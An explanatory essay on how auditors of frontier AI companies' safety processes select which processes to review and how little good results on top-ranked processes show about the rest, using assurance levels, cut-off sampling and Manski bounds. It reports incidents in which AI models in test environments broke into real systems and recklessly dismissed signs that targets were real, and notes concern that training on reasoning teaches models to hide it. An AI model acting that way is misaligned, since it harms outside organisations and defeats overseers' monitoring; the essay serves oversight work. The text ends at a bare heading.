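# What a Risk-Ranked Audit Sample Shows About Unreviewed AI Safety Processes

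## What the auditor is asked to conclude

In an audit, an independent party gathers evidence about an organisation and gives an opinion on it that outsiders can rely on. Accounting firms audit the books of listed companies every year. In 2026, US lawmakers, the White House and several AI companies began to arrange for audits of the steps AI companies take to keep their models from doing harm. These audits cover companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

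An auditor can rarely examine everything an AI company does for safety. Auditors naturally start with the riskiest activities, and the rest are left for a later year or never examined. But most readers of the audit opinion want to know about the company as a whole, so the auditor has to decide how far a good result on the examined activities supports any conclusion about the rest.

### Safety processes, and what makes one adequate

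A safety process is a repeatable activity meant to keep an AI company's risks down. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state law of 2026, contains a list of ten practices that a large developer must describe in a published safety framework. Half of them are easy to picture as processes:

- testing whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, against thresholds that the company has defined;
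- reviewing the test results and the safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, from theft and tampering;
- identifying serious safety incidents and responding to them;
- managing the risks of the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the mechanisms for overseeing it.

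Ten headings can easily cover a hundred processes, since a company may run separate capability tests for cyberattacks and for biology, and a separate release review for each product. Each process has one or more controls, which are specific checks or barriers such as a required sign-off.

A process is adequate if it passes two tests, and inadequate if it fails either. The process must be designed so that it would meet its purpose if people followed it, and people must carry it out as designed. Suppose a named safety lead has to sign a release review before a model goes out. If the rule covers new models but not changes to existing ones, the design is weak, because giving an existing model a new tool can change what a malicious user can do with it. If the rule covers everything but a team ships on Friday and collects the signature on Monday, the design may be fine, but the team did not follow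 it. Auditors call the Friday release a deviation, which is one occasion on which staff did not carry out a control as prescribed.

The distinction matters for interpreting companies' commitments. An auditor who checks only whether a control works as intended could pass one that stops nothing. The auditor could also pass a control that nobody uses if they read only the policy.

### Who commissions the audits

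The most prominent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord's wording on models that break into technical systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

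The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended and whether staff fix the problems found;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same kind of check from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and sees to it that the company acts on them.

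Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Read literally, this does not require the auditor to assess whether their design is adequate. The Accord is also voluntary, and National Law Review points out that it contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish the results.

The dates came later, after the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. According to the White House statement that followed, carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have the independent board committee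 meet by the January date to review compliance. So the auditors may well arrive a month before the standards they could use to judge the controls are in place. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Act in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires such audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It begins on 1 January 2028, so as of December 2026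 no state yet obliges an AI company to undergo a safety audit.

The two AI laws that California Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require companies to hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a mandate. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI rules without registering, and auditors can also seek an optional state credential. An audit may help a company in court, where it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the company's model caused harm. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

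In Illinois, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the whole section of the Act on safety frameworks, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. This is a conclusion about the company, regardless of what share of its processes the auditor examined. The Illinois report must also describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and a California report must describe the audit's limitations. Readers of either report should therefore be able to tell roughly what the auditor left out, unless the company has redacted it.

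### Why the auditor has to choose

Qualified auditors are scarce. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo holds that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit any role it lacks. He also thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, the time the company's staff can spend in interviews also limits the audit.

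Suppose a small team needs one week to review one process in depth by reading its documents, interviewing the people who run it and checking records of its past use. The team could review 20 processes in 20 weeks, but 120 would take more than two years, and by then the company will have changed many of the processes reviewed at the start. A second and third team would shorten the wait, if the client could find and pay for them.

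The auditor therefore selects which processes to review, usually from a risk ranking, which orders them by how much harm their failure could do, how likely that failure is, or both. There is a strong case for starting at the top, because a fault there does the most harm and the company can repair it soonest if the auditor finds it first. Choosing items for a known feature such as high risk is called specific-item selection, and auditing standards do not count it as sampling.

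### Levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to grade this for AI companies, proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The names of the lower levels borrow the terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance from auditing in other industries. The auditor takes more of the company's claims on trust at the lower levels and aims to detect deliberate deception at the highest.

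| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What the audit cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to one system, plus some non-public information about it | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; safety documents; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
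| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view inside all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; short-notice inspections; tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks do not know of |

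Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are loose and very uncertain. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced few to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought early versions of both might be possible during 2027 with enough investment.

AAL-2 matters most here because it is the most demanding level within reach and the first at which the auditor looks broadly at company practices. Auditors at this level repeat a sample of the company's own model tests to see whether staff ran them as described. They read release checklists and records of how staff escalated concerns, and ask people in different departments how decisions get made in practice. On this account, that is enough to expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice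 in the areas examined.

Brundage and colleagues state that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect problems in systems or processes outside the sample, and that the auditors assume the sampled areas are representative. Their example conclusion for this level is correspondingly narrow. The auditor repeats the company's capability tests and confirms that "the release gate was followed for this deployment", but does not mention other deployments.

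Such an assumption may be true, but the audit doesn't test it. How plausible it is depends on how the auditor chose the areas, and an auditor who chose the riskiest ones chose them because they differ from the rest. The paper uses "abstraction error" for the wider mistake of treating a partial view of a company as enough to judge the whole. One variety, "portfolio blindness", occurs when an auditor finds a company's flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere, perhaps an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product. The finding about the flagship is still true, and it misleads only if someone takes it as representative of the company.

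### Twenty processes reviewed, a hundred not

In a hypothetical case, a company lists 120 safety processes and ranks them by risk. The auditor reviews the 20 highest-ranked processes (the top group) in depth and finds each one adequate in both design and operation. The auditor knows little about the other 100 (the remainder) beyond their names and ranks.

The auditor now has to write something. The board committee is waiting for the report, perhaps a regulator too, and neither has much use for a sentence that stops at a sixth of the company's processes. At least four conclusions are on offer, each reaching further from what the auditor examined:

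1. The 20 processes in the top group are adequate.
2. Few of the 100 processes in the remainder are inadequate.
3. None of the 100 is inadequate.
4. The company's risk is acceptable.

The claim about the top group covers only the processes the auditor reviewed, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the rest. It can still be wrong, because the auditor may miss a visible fault or work from records that someone has edited to look better.

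The claim that few of the 100 processes are inadequate covers processes nobody opened. Nobody can check it until "few" has a number, since at most 3 of the 100 is a very different claim from at most 15. It also matters which processes are inadequate. Three faulty processes at the bottom of the ranking may be only a nuisance, while three just below the cut, in places 21 to 23, could be nearly as serious as a failure in the top group.

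The claim that "none" of the unreviewed processes is inadequate is the same kind of claim with the number set at zero, so a single inadequate process makes it false. A company would most like to use this wording on its website.

The number of inadequate processes does not determine whether a company's risk is acceptable. All 120 processes could be adequate and the risk still too high, because the company has no process for some danger that nobody thought to list. Processes that are adequate individually may also combine badly. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a company can guard its public product well and its stored model weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. Conversely, a company might have two or three inadequate processes that matter little, and most people would accept its level of risk. Somebody also has to decide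 how much risk is acceptable, and inspecting processes cannot settle that.

People easily confuse these four in ordinary speech. A company that announces "our auditor found no inadequate process" has accurately reported the review of its top group, but many readers will take this to mean that the company is safe.

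## Listing and ranking the safety processes

The company supplies the figure of 120 processes. If its staff forgot 30 others, the auditor has unknowingly reviewed 20 out of 150, and any statement about the other 100 on the list leaves those 30 out. The ranking determines which processes the auditor reviews. The auditor should therefore test both the list and the ranking before relying on either.

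### Building the list

A company with an internal audit team may already have a list. Internal auditors check the company's own controls and report to the board, which keeps them independent of the managers they check. They call the list of everything they could examine the "audit universe". Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, show how to build one for an AI company. They start with a risk, work out how it could happen, and break each path into steps. Every step where the company could stop the harm is a candidate for the list.

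Their worked example is a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders who misuse a model. It yields five entries: the test for dangerous cyber capabilities, the classifier (a filter that blocks harmful outputs), monitoring after release, incident response, and the way managers decide on deployment. Some entries guard against several risks. Incident response, for instance, would also appear in an analysis of stolen model weights, so the auditor should list it once and note every risk it addresses.

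Working from risks can expose a step for which the company has no process. The auditor should report such a gap as a separate finding, since nobody can review a process that doesn't exist. But the method only covers risks that someone has thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field lacks stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. An auditor should expect to add risks to the list every year.

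### Checking the list against other records

Financial auditors have long had the problem of incomplete lists. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, covers it in paragraph 17 of its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unpaid bills that a company left out of its books, the auditor can instead sample the payments the company made later and check whether the books had shown each debt.

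For safety processes, the auditor likewise needs records that somebody kept for another purpose. At least four kinds are useful:

- Compute use. Training a large model, or running one widely in-house, takes many chips and leaves usage logs and bills. The auditor can pick large blocks of use and ask which safety processes covered them. Brundage and colleagues warn that gaps in a company's account of its compute may mean that it doesn't fully understand its own activities, or that it is trying to mislead the auditor.
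- Deployments. Server logs show which model versions people could use, including previews for business partners and versions tuned for a single customer. Each of them should lead back to a release review.
- Staff roles. An engineer who spends half the week checking outside testers' equipment is carrying out a safety process, whether or not anyone has listed it. Conversely, a listed process for which nobody is responsible may exist only on paper.
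- Incidents. For each incident or near miss, the auditor asks which process should have prevented it or caught it. If the list has no such process, it is incomplete.

Ideally, these records should come from people who did not help compile the list, such as the finance staff who pay for the chips. Suppose the auditor traces 40 deployments and finds no listed process for 3 of them. Adding the missing processes only partly fixes the list, because whatever caused those omissions has probably caused others. The auditor should find out why the processes were missing and search for more wherever the same reason applies.

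Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. The AI agent it had used to search for the relevant runs had missed a set of them. Staff found the missing runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, so no sample of them could have included it. Anthropic then searched a deliberately broad collection of about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

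### What counts as one item

The auditor also has to decide what to count. The unit could be a process, such as the company's release review, or one run of that process, such as the release review of one model in March.

Suppose the auditor examines 60 release reviews and finds that staff carried out every control as prescribed. This is good evidence about how staff carry out that process. The PCAOB standard happens to use the same number as an example: if a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk of a true deviation rate above 5%. (If staff skipped the control 5% of the time, the chance of 60 clean results in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.)

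But the 60 reviews are evidence about one process, not about 60. They probably share a rulebook, a team and a form. If the rulebook fails to cover changes to existing models, all 60 reviews have the same gap, and staff may have followed the faulty rule perfectly each time. The number of items in the evidence therefore depends on the question:

| Question | What the auditor counts | What 60 clean release reviews contribute |
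|---|---|---|
| Do staff carry out the release review as prescribed? | Occasions | 60 items |
| Is the release review adequate? | Occasions, plus a separate check of the design | Evidence on practice only |
| How many of the company's processes are inadequate? | Processes | At most 1 item |

If the auditor checked 60 records for each of the 20 processes in the top group, they could truthfully report checking 1,200 records. They would still have reviewed only 20 of the 120 processes.

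The auditor can also miss items when sampling the occasions on which a process should have run. If the auditor takes the 60 reviews from a folder of completed reviews, the sample cannot include a release that went out with no review. The auditor should draw releases from the deployment log and then look for each one's review.

A company can also change the count by dividing its activities differently. If it has 60 products and describes a "release review process" for each, it can fill half the list with what is really one process. A sensible rule is to treat activities as one process when the same people run them under the same written procedure, so that a fault in one would very likely be a fault in all. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor also treats two or more controls as a single procedure when it takes all of them together to reduce a risk. The auditor should choose the rule before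 the first result comes in, because afterwards it is tempting to split the processes that passed and merge the ones that failed.

### Risks that fall between the entries

An auditor with a complete list can still misjudge the company by looking at each entry separately. Brundage and colleagues divide these abstraction errors into four kinds.

To avoid portfolio blindness (judging a company by its flagship product), the auditor needs to know which models each listed process covers. The auditor should also look for models that no process covers, such as a partner's preview version with weaker safeguards.

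Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the auditor reviews it. Suppose the auditor reviews a model in March that cannot browse the web, and in April engineers connect it to a search engine and relax one of its filters. The auditor's finding no longer applies to the model that people use. The entry for a process should therefore include the date of the audit and the settings the auditor examined, and the list should include the company's process for approving such changes.

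Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model that refuses to plan a break-in when a user asks in a chat may still help with one inside a program that splits the job into harmless-looking steps and passes the results from one tool to the next. If one team tests the model and another tests the tools, both processes may be adequate, but nobody has tested the combination. Conversely, strong controls around a model with dangerous abilities can keep the risk low.

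Finally, a boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public product well but not the weights, research code and training systems behind it. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

Along with a longer list, the remedy requires someone to examine how the processes connect. The simplest way to ensure this is to list that work as a process, with an owner and a rank.

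### What a risk score combines

Once the list is ready, the auditor ranks it. Ziosi and colleagues draw on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. The usual way to turn the two into one score is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Take two hypothetical processes:

| Process | Severity if it fails | Probability that it fails in a year | Score |
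|---|---|---|---|
| A: protecting model weights from theft | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B: reviewing reports of misuse | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

A ranks above B even though B is four times as likely to fail, so the ranking is a poor guide to where the faults are. An auditor with time for only one review should still choose A if the aim is to guard against the larger expected harm. The auditor should ask the company for both the likelihood and the severity of failure and keep them in separate columns, because the auditor cannot tell from the score alone which of the two makes a process rank high.

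Even the probability-of-failure column is only a rough indication of whether a process is inadequate in the sense that matters for the audit opinion. An adequate process can fail once through bad luck, and an inadequate one can go a year without trouble because nobody happened to attack it.

Many companies grade risks instead of measuring them. Staff commonly grade likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two grades. A score of 15 can then mean a severe harm that is moderately likely or a moderate harm that is almost certain. In Gomez and colleagues' hypothetical risk register, three of the five risks are rated 15, so the rating gives no reason to review one of them before another. Adding grades together isn't meaningful either, because nobody has established that an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2. Grades may be good enough for sorting a list, but to compare the total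 risk of two groups, the auditor needs estimates in a common unit, such as expected financial loss or expected deaths.

The auditor must also decide which risk to score. Gomez and colleagues recommend concentrating audit effort where "residual risk" is highest, meaning the risk that remains after the company's controls are applied. This is sensible if someone already knows how well the controls work, but a first audit is meant to find that out. If staff are too confident about a control, they will score the residual risk too low, and the process will rank too low to be reviewed. Earlier audit results can correct such scores, as Gomez and colleagues suggest, but only for processes that somebody has audited. For the first ranking, the auditor should also score each process as if it had no controls, and look closely at any process that ranks high on that score but low on residual risk.

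### How much risk the remainder can hold

The word "remainder" sounds minor, but a hundred small risks can exceed twenty large ones. Suppose each of the 20 processes in the top group has an expected harm of 0.05 a year, and each of the other 100 has an expected harm of 0.02:

- top group: 20 × 0.05 = 1.0
- remainder: 100 × 0.02 = 2.0

The ranking is correct, because every process in the top group is riskier than every process below it. But two thirds of the total risk is in processes that the auditor did not review. When unreviewed processes outnumber reviewed ones five to one, they carry more than half of the total risk if they are, on average, more than one fifth as risky as the reviewed ones.

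Mistaken scores can make the remainder riskier than it appears. Suppose a process in the remainder would cause an expected harm of 2 a year without controls. Staff believe its controls prevent 99% of this, which leaves 0.02. If the controls prevent only 90%, the expected harm is 0.2, four times that of a process in the top group.

If the processes in the top group averaged 0.5 instead of 0.05, they would total 10, or five times as much as the remainder. People who worry mainly about catastrophes may find this more realistic for an AI company, because a stolen model or help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than hundreds of ordinary failures. Whether they are right depends on the company's scores, which the auditor can add up before deciding how many processes to review. Adding the scores assumes that each process's harm is separate, so the total will be wrong if one process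 backs up another or if several tend to fail at once, which a later section covers.

Financial auditors allow for the same problem. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who samples only part of an account should ordinarily set a lower limit on acceptable error for that part than for the whole account, because errors elsewhere could add to it. The standard also requires auditors to examine individually any items too important to leave to chance, and lets them sample the other items that need testing. The top group belongs with the items examined individually, and the remainder could be sampled, but in the example so far nobody has done so. Inspectors in some other fields may skip items that are minor even when taken together, but that exception would not cover a remainder with two thirds of the risk.

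### Who should do the ranking

The people who run a process know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad review. If they suspect it is weak, they can keep it from being audited by giving it a low risk score. They should therefore supply the facts, such as how often the process runs and what has gone wrong, and someone else should assign the scores.

In risk-based internal audit, the chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit team, is responsible for listing and ranking what could be reviewed. Gomez and colleagues describe how this would work at an AI company. The team first studies the company's strategy and safety commitments. It then identifies the risks and scores them by likelihood and impact, using incident records, test results and security assessments. From these it builds the audit universe and drafts a plan of which units to review, when, and with what skills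 and access. The reviews begin only after the board, or a board committee acting on its behalf, approves the plan.

Gomez and colleagues' sample plan starts with the tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, because the remaining risk there is highest and rising. It allows 100 days for that review, another 100 for the safety classifier and 80 for incident response. The figures are illustrative, but at that depth 20 reviews would take about 1,900 days of work, so when the board approves a plan, it also decides what to leave unexamined. The older alternative, auditing every area in rotation, spends time on minor processes but eventually reaches every process, whereas a purely risk-based plan could leave a low-ranked process unreviewed indefinitely. They allow for a mixture of the two.

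Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess risks at least annually, which Gomez and colleagues consider too slow for frontier AI. They recommend updating the plan at least periodically, for instance every quarter. A new tool or a new group of users can move a process from 80th to 10th in the ranking within a few weeks.

An external auditor can start from the internal team's ranking but shouldn't adopt it unchanged. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen. They also warn that auditors easily drift towards what is most legible, which may not be what is riskiest. As a safeguard, the auditor can score the processes before seeing the company's scores. If the company ranks a process 95th and the auditor ranks it 15th, one of them has probably misunderstood it, and it is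 worth finding out which one before the reviews begin.

### Two failures in supporting processes

Supporting processes are especially hard to score because they do little to prevent harm directly, but other safety processes depend on them. Anthropic disclosed two failures of such processes in 2026.

The first led to the break-ins described above. An outside partner, Irregular, had built cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is normal in tests of what a model can do. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company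 with the same name as the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The process that failed was therefore a simple check, before each test, that the environment was isolated.

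The second failure concerns training. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and companies read it to catch misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of training runs to train on this reasoning by accident. The company tries hard to avoid this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and overhauled the system behind them. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations.

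A mistake in the training set-up can thus weaken a control that another team runs, even if that control passes its own review. Other developers take the same danger seriously. According to Google's safety report, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can keep monitoring its models' reasoning.

We do not know how Anthropic had ranked the processes that failed, so these cases cannot show that a risk ranking misled the company. The closest evidence is about its priorities. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy as part of a company-wide effort, and it later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It also wrote that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Both remarks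 suggest that the company had given these areas too little attention, but neither shows how it ranked the processes.

The cases suggest that the auditor should set the severity of a supporting process by the worst harm that its failure could let through, including harm that another process is supposed to prevent. For example, the check of a testing partner's network settings is there to contain a model that is trying to break into computers with its safeguards switched off. It therefore belongs near the top of the list, even though a company might reasonably describe it as a routine technical task and give it a severity of 1.

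## Whether good results at the top carry down the ranking

The auditor now has good results for the 20 riskiest processes. Someone at the company will probably argue that the other 100 must therefore be adequate too. This kind of argument often works. For example, an engineer who loads the ten thinnest links of a chain and sees them hold can reasonably trust the thicker links, because a thicker link of the same steel is stronger.

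For the argument to work on safety processes, four premises have to be true:

1. Higher-ranked processes are more likely to be inadequate than lower-ranked ones.
2. The company does not take extra care over a process because it ranks high.
3. The same standard applies to every process.
4. The company did not prepare the top group for review because it foresaw what the auditor would choose.

The chain meets all four conditions because thin links are weaker, the maker used the same steel throughout, every link has to carry the same load, and nobody reinforced the thin ones before the test. Safety processes can violate any of these conditions. For instance, a process may rank high only because its failure would be severe, as the protection of model weights did in the earlier example.

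A sensible company assigns its most experienced staff to its riskiest processes and checks those processes more often. The better it manages risk this way, the less those processes resemble the rest, and the less an auditor can learn about the rest from them.

Standards often differ too. Company policy might require an independent test every year for high-risk processes and accept a manager's word for the others. That can be a reasonable use of money, but the 20 good results then come from processes that had to pass a test the other 100 didn't have to pass.

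Whether the company foresaw the selection depends on how the auditor made it and who knew about it in advance. Staff who supply the facts for a ranking can usually guess which processes will rank highest.

### The rule against projecting the results

Financial auditors are not allowed to argue that good results on the riskiest items carry over to the rest. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lets an auditor test every item, pick specific items, or draw a sample. Specific items include those that look suspicious or particularly prone to risk, those with a history of error, and all items above a certain amount. Under the standard, results from items chosen this way "cannot be projected to the entire population".

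Suppose a company's finance director approves invoices above $1 million and a clerk approves the rest. An auditor checks every invoice above $1 million and finds no errors. That check is well worth doing if those invoices account for 80% of the money, but it provides no evidence about how accurately the clerk approves the smaller ones.

The rule limits only what the auditor can conclude from those tests alone. Under the standard, the auditor should combine tests with other relevant evidence, which can include separate evidence about the remainder. Examining every item in one part of a population also counts as a complete examination of that part. The conclusion about the top group therefore carries no sampling risk, although the reviewers may still have missed something.

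The PCAOB's standards don't bind an auditor of AI safety processes, but the reasoning still applies because it concerns how the auditor chose the items and doesn't depend on accounting.

### Cut-off sampling

Statisticians use the term "cut-off sampling" for a design like the auditor's. For example, a statistics office estimating an industry's total sales may survey every firm above a certain size and none below it. Small firms are numerous and expensive to survey, and they add little to the total.

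In a random sample, the statistician weights each result by one divided by the item's chance of selection. An item with a one-in-five chance counts as five, representing itself and four others that weren't drawn. Each of the 20 processes in the top group was certain to be selected, so it has a weight of 1 and represents only itself. The other 100 had no chance of selection, so their weight is undefined, and no weighting of the 20 results can produce an estimate for them.

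The statistics office can accept this because it usually knows from other records, such as tax returns, that the small firms make only a few per cent of the sales. Even a large error in estimating their sales would hardly change the total.

An auditor can sometimes use the same reasoning. If the top group holds five sixths of the scored risk, as in one of the earlier examples, the auditor could truthfully report that the processes holding that share are adequate, without projecting to the rest. That statement would be only as reliable as the scores. If the remainder holds two thirds of the risk, as in the other example, stopping after the 20th process is a poor way to judge the company.

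### The widest range the evidence allows

If the sample can't produce an estimate for the unreviewed processes, the auditor can still work out the range of possible results. The economist Charles Manski's method is to assume the best possible values for the missing results, then the worst, which gives the two ends of the range.

Let *q* be the share of the 100 unreviewed processes that are adequate. Then:

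adequate share of all 120 = (20/120) × 1 + (100/120) × *q*

If all 100 are inadequate, *q* is 0 and the adequate share is 20/120, or 16.7%. If all 100 are adequate, the share is 100%. The evidence from the top group is consistent with any figure between the two.

The range is 83.3 percentage points wide, which is the share of processes that nobody reviewed. Reviewing the same 20 more thoroughly would not narrow it. To narrow it to 10 points by review alone, the auditor would have to examine 108 of the 120 processes.

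Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the method early in the pandemic, when health authorities mostly tested close contacts of known cases and people with symptoms. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without any assumption about the untested, the test results narrowed the state's infection rate only to a range more than 99.5 percentage points wide.

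The 20 results don't rule out that all 100 unreviewed processes are inadequate, but few people would believe this, and the bounds don't imply that it is likely. An auditor who thinks the true figure is near the top of the range must have a reason beyond these results, and should be able to state it.

### What the ranking adds if it works

Manski and Molinari explicitly assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, which they call testing monotonicity. With this assumption and an allowance for inaccurate tests, the range of possible infection rates shrank to 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York, and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy. These ranges are still wide, but they rule out many possible rates.

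The corresponding assumption for the audit is that the share of inadequate processes in the remainder is no higher than the share in the top group. The four premises are needed to make this believable. If the assumption holds and the reviewers made no mistakes, the remainder has no inadequate processes, because the top group has none. The possible range for the overall share of adequate processes then narrows from between 16.7% and 100% to exactly 100%. This narrowing comes entirely from the assumption, since the auditor has reviewed no additional processes.

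Even an auditor who trusts the ranking should not go that far. One reason is that reviewers miss things. Manski and Molinari supposed that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were in fact infected. When no test is positive, their formula limits the rate among the untested to the largest share of negative results that could be wrong. For the audit this gives:

| Largest share of "adequate" verdicts that could be wrong | Most inadequate in the top group | Most inadequate in the remainder | Adequate share of all 120 |
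|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 2 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 90% to 100% |
| 40% | 8 of 20 | 40 of 100 | 60% to 100% |

A shallow review therefore leaves more room for undetected faults in both groups. For each fault the reviewers might have missed in the top group, there could be five more in the remainder, because the remainder is five times as large.

The other reason is luck. Suppose each of the 20 processes in the top group independently had the same chance *p* of being inadequate. The chance that all 20 turn out adequate is (1 − *p*)^20, which is still 5% when *p* is 13.9%. At the usual 95% confidence, the clean result is therefore compatible with each process having had nearly a one-in-seven chance of being inadequate. If the chance for lower-ranked processes could be as high as that but no higher, about 14 of the 100 might be inadequate on average. With a working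 ranking and perfect reviewers, the auditor could perhaps defend the claim that "few" are inadequate, meaning something like 14, but not that "none" are. The figure would be even less certain if processes shared a cause of failure.

### What if the ranking is wrong?

The assumption may also be false. *How many people are infected?* (2020), a study of Austria, allows for the opposite case, in which tested people are less likely to be infected than untested people. In an audit, the equivalent is that the top-ranked processes are in better condition than the rest, which may well happen if the company looks after them better.

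*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) describes a range of possibilities for how well testing targets infected people. At one end, targeting is perfect and no untested person is infected. In the middle, testing is unselective and the infection rate is the same among tested and untested people. At the other end is what Stoye calls "perfectly wrong targeting", where every untested person is infected.

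An auditor can turn the same dial. Suppose the reviewers missed 2 inadequate processes in the top group, so that the odds of a process there being inadequate are 2 to 18. The number in the remainder then depends on how its odds compare:

| Odds of inadequacy in the top group, compared with the remainder | Inadequate in the remainder | Adequate share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | About 4 of 100 | 95% |
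| The same | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| One third as high | 25 of 100 | 77.5% |

All three rows use the same evidence from the top group. A board committee that sees the table can judge how much of the conclusion comes from the reviews and how much from confidence in the ranking.

In the pandemic, such confidence was justified because people mostly got tested when they had signs of the disease. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) relies on the same fact and describes the assumption as mild. If officials had tested surgeons because an infected surgeon can do more harm than an infected baker, the assumption would have been much harder to justify, since that choice would have given no reason to think that surgeons catch the disease more often.

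Recent incidents, overdue reviews, high staff turnover and frequent requests for exceptions are all plausible signs that a process is inadequate. A company whose audit ranking gives heavy weight to these signs has a better case for inferring from good results at the top that lower-ranked processes are also adequate than a company that ranks by worst possible harm. The processes that could do the most harm aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be inadequate.

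The best justification for assuming that good results carry down the ranking would be a track record showing that high-ranked processes have failed review more often than low-ranked ones. But an auditor who always starts at the top and runs out of time never reviews the low-ranked processes needed to compile that record. Tax authorities, audit regulators and pollution inspectors have all examined both targeted and random cases. Their experience bears on whether targeting finds more faults and, separately, whether the results from targeted cases also hold for untargeted ones.

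### Tax audits chosen by score and at random

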